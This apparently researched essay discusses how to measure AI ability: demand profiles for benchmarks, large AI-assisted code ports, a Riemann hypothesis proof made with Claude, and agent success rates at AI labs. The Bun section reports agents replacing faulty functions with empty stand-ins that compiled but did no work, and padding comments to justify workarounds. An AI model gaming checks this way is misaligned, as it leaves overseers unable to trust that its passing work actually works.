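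Researchers can find out what a question tests by rating its demands before any model attempts it. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated questions from existing benchmarks on 18 scales, which cover demands such as logical reasoning, attention, specialised knowledge and understanding other people's minds. One scale, volume, reflects how long a competent person would need, so a question can score high for length and low for reasoning, or the reverse. They estimated a model's ability on each scale from the level of demand at which its success rate falls to about half.

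The result is a profile of abilities instead of a single score, and it can explain why a model fails as well as how often. A calculator would score very high on arithmetic and have no measurable ability at anything else. The study also found that some benchmarks require abilities they weren't meant to test. A model that does badly on a logic test, for example, may lack background knowledge. One weakness of the method is that the scales reflect people's ideas about what makes a question demanding. If counting zeros in a grid looks trivial to the people who write the scales, they may give it low ratings and fail to predict that a model will struggle with it.

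A task isn't a test of generality just because people find it hard. A question that one person in a million can answer may require only a single ability that a model has practised heavily. Easy tasks can be a better test if they differ enough from one another and from the model's training data. Once a model has solved fifty olympiad problems, an engineer would probably learn less about its generality from a fifty-first than from asking it to learn an unfamiliar game, count the squares on the board and copy down the result.

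## AI at work: long projects, hard proofs and everyday research tasks

Records of real projects are another way to find out whether long tasks and hard tasks make different demands on AI, because people at work give it whatever they need done, while benchmark designers choose tasks they can score.

| Work done in 2026 | What was long | What was hard | Who split up the work | How people checked it |
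|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving Bun, a set of JavaScript tools, to a new language | 535,496 lines of code | Keeping its behaviour the same under different rules about memory | One engineer, with Claude's help | The old program's tests |
| Moving GitHub's Copilot agent software to a new language | More than 800,000 lines of new code | Replacing parts while the whole stayed in use | Probably GitHub's engineers | Automated tests and human review |
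| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | The first version of the proof, at 17 million lines | Finding an argument that nobody had found since 1859 | A mathematician at first, with Claude doing more later | A program that verifies every step |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | Up to eight hours of human work in the main figures | Unknown, because OpenAI grouped the tasks by time | The researchers who delegated them | An AI system that judged the outcomes |

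### Translating half a million lines in 11 days

Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in about a year, in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and Bun crashed or leaked memory when its code did this too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to move it to Rust. Agents running a pre-release version of Claude did it in 11 days in May. Claude's developer, Anthropic, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

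The job was easy to divide because each of the old program's 1,448 Zig files showed what the Rust replacement had to do. An agent could translate one file without designing anything. Two more agents then looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the code changes, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

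None of the new code worked at first. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the software sorted by part of the program and divided among the agents. The agents then worked through Bun's tests, which could run on both the Zig and Rust versions because the team had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. On Linux there were 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

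A project of about three person-years thus became thousands of short tasks, most of which produced an error message if they failed. At one mistake per 1,000 lines, the million lines of new code would have contained about 1,000 mistakes, so the project depended on finding and repairing them rather than on the agents being extraordinarily accurate.

Some of the repairs were hard. In one file, the new code passed a block of memory to a library and released it before the library had finished with it. The library would have kept using the memory and then released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, and a reviewer agent caught the fault only because it considered how the library behaves. Sumner also wanted to split the program into about 100 parts that could compile separately, which ruled out circular dependencies between them. Deciding where each piece of code belonged was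 therefore a design problem rather than a series of simple, repetitive tasks.

### What the engineer still decided

Sumner decided to replace everything at once, because temporary code joining old and new parts would have been painful to work with. He also asked for a literal translation, so that his team would recognise the result. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all of them.

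For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code began to undo one another's work, so he banned the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked them to make every part compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did none of the work. The agents were also writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

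The agents wrote nearly all the code and found most of the faults, but Sumner chose the plan and recognised when a passed check didn't show that the code worked. The project took about a hundredth of the engineering time he estimated people would need. That comparison leaves out the years his team had spent on the original program and its tests, without which the agents would have had nothing to copy or check against.

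The tests also missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, and his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always ran the line, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users get, so in that version the file was no longer added.

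Some outside evidence suggests that the port works in practice. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had used it since June and that hardly anyone had noticed. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found a version number of Bun that its developers hadn't yet formally released, which supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code had been using the port.

GitHub took the piecemeal approach that Sumner had rejected. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub's engineers replaced the software over about 14.5 weeks in 128 batches, averaging more than 6,000 lines each. A connecting layer let the old and new parts run together, so GitHub could keep releasing updates. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes. A fault that appeared after one batch probably came from that batch, which made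 it easier to find.

Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. The $120,000 doesn't include the time people spent on work such as reviewing the code.

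Both projects are strong evidence that agents can handle very long projects when a working program already defines success. A team inventing a new product has no such program to compare its work against, so it couldn't divide and check the work in the same way.

### A proof that was hard at any length

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, a known estimate of the number of primes below any large number x has an error not much larger than the square root of x. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for 167 years without success, so few tasks have been harder when measured by success rate.

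The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed four days later. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

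Bun's port, at about a million lines, is 13 times as long as the short proof and about a seventeenth as long as the first one. If length showed how hard a result was to produce, the port would be both much harder and much easier than proving the same theorem. A formal proof can grow very long by repeating similar arguments or writing out calculations that a more general step would cover, and this extra length doesn't affect how hard it was to find the idea.

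Alpöge did part of the work, guiding the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Choosing an approach can be the hardest part of a proof, so his early guidance may have mattered a great deal. But many excellent mathematicians had chosen approaches before him and failed to finish, and Claude seems to have finished this one faster than he could follow. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, and weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone. A good test of the latter would be to give Claude another famous problem with no guidance on the approach.

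Anyone can run the checker, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic that the proof is correct, though they do have to trust its account of who did what. Lean's check is also more thorough than the software engineers' tests, because it examines every step of an argument, while tests try a program in many cases and can miss others. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what Riemann meant, but that requires reading far less than the whole proof.

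Mathematics is more fragile without such a check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others that day. Getting a sign right is easy, but one wrong sign in a chain of dependent results can invalidate several theorems.

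### What success stories leave out

A single success, even after many failures, proves that something is possible, but it doesn't show how often the same method works. During the port of Bun, Sumner wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", in a comment that the Hacker News user legerdemain later quoted. If he had thrown it out, few people would have heard of the attempt.

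*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists rewrites at five companies, including Shopify and Discord, whose projects were still in progress. It lists no abandoned rewrites, so readers can't tell whether five companies tried or fifty. Alpöge's proof is similarly limited as evidence about open problems in general, because it doesn't come with a count of the problems on which Claude made no progress.

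Selection also affects which kinds of work people give to agents. An engineer who knows that agents need clear checks will give them a project with many checks and keep one that has none. Successes are then concentrated in work that is easy to verify, and an observer may conclude that agents can manage long projects in general. Estimating how often agents succeed requires counting their failures too.

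### How often agents finish researchers' tasks

OpenAI has begun to publish such counts for its own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September, and OpenAI followed it in November with a second report under the same main title. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task:

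| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September report explains how OpenAI made its earlier estimates. An AI agent examined records of the work, judged whether each task had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI used this time as a stand-in for difficulty. As with METR's horizons, this puts a tedious three-hour job in the same group as a baffling one that takes just as long.

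OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear, the published success rate would be 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Messy tasks are probably the most likely to be left out, because it is harder to tell whether they succeeded. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, but EconoTimes doesn't describe the changes, so it is unclear how much this problem affects the newer figures.

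People also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. Suppose agents can do half of the easier three-hour tasks and a tenth of the harder ones. If a third of the delegated tasks are easier, the agents succeed 23% of the time. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to 90%, the success rate rises to 46%, even though the agents haven't improved.

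The rising success rate could also understate the improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. The September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. Given how much models improved on fixed benchmarks over the same months, better agents probably explain much of the increase in the success rate, but OpenAI's figures can't show how much. OpenAI could find out by giving October's agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

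The researchers still supplied most of the direction. In the September report, high-level planning made up a very small share of what agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed a human to intervene at least once. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas they were asked about from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

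Anthropic has published a measure of how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, the share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people, so a week of routine repairs counts for far more than an hour spent choosing the right experiment. The measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

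### Watching a training run and writing serving code

In OpenAI's figures for 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. These rates alone do not show that serving code is more difficult for agents.

That conclusion would be justified only if the monitoring and coding tasks were about equally long, but EconoTimes, which reports both figures, does not give the tasks' lengths. If most monitoring tasks took minutes and most coding tasks took a day, length could explain part of the gap.

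However, length alone would explain the whole gap only if the coding tasks were far longer than the monitoring tasks. In October, the odds of success were about 37% lower for tasks of four to eight hours than for tasks of two to four hours. If each doubling of length lowers the odds by that much, the coding tasks would need to be about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks, for example ten hours against 15 minutes. This calculation is rough because the two length groups may also have contained different kinds of work, but it suggests that something besides length was involved.

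Success may also mean different things in the two categories. A training run may have nothing wrong with it most of the time, so an agent that monitors it and correctly reports no problem could count as successful. Serving code has to work, and it probably has to fit into a large system that other people wrote. To compare the two fairly, OpenAI would have to publish success rates for tasks of the same length in each category, and count separately the monitoring tasks in which something went wrong.

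### Why company figures fall so far below benchmarks

Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success. At Google, the gap is 41-fold. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, while real work is far messier. He also finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

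Naam estimates his benchmark figures by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, into a time horizon of the kind METR measures. He responds to several objections, including that the ECI may not be the best measure for this purpose.

The objection has some merit against his most extreme comparison. For the leading models on 1 September, Naam's method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. But the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models is a horizon at 50% success, and in Zhao's curves the 80% horizon is only about a tenth to a quarter as long. That would put the 80% horizon of the best public models at roughly three to seven hours, or 14 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap is still large, but 133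 times looks too high, at least for public models.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing less than OpenAI, so Anthropic's agents might do much better on real work. This could affect the comparison with the leading models, but it can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because for those Naam matched each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for the same models.

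The remaining objection is that some real research tasks are impossible. A benchmark designer usually makes sure a task can be done, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's hardware, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. Even a few such tasks greatly shorten a horizon measured at 80% success. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a METR curve as steep as GPT-5's, this would make the 80% horizon nearly six times shorter but shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 19% were impossible, that alone could explain a gap as large as those Naam found.

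The choice of 80% therefore matters a good deal. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their horizon at 50% success is probably between two and three hours. That is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, a much smaller gap than Naam's, though the two figures may be for different models. OpenAI could test the explanation by publishing success rates for its shortest tasks. If agents still fail at nearly a fifth of the jobs that take a person two minutes, many of the failures have little to do with length, and people should try those jobs too, to see whether anyone can do them.
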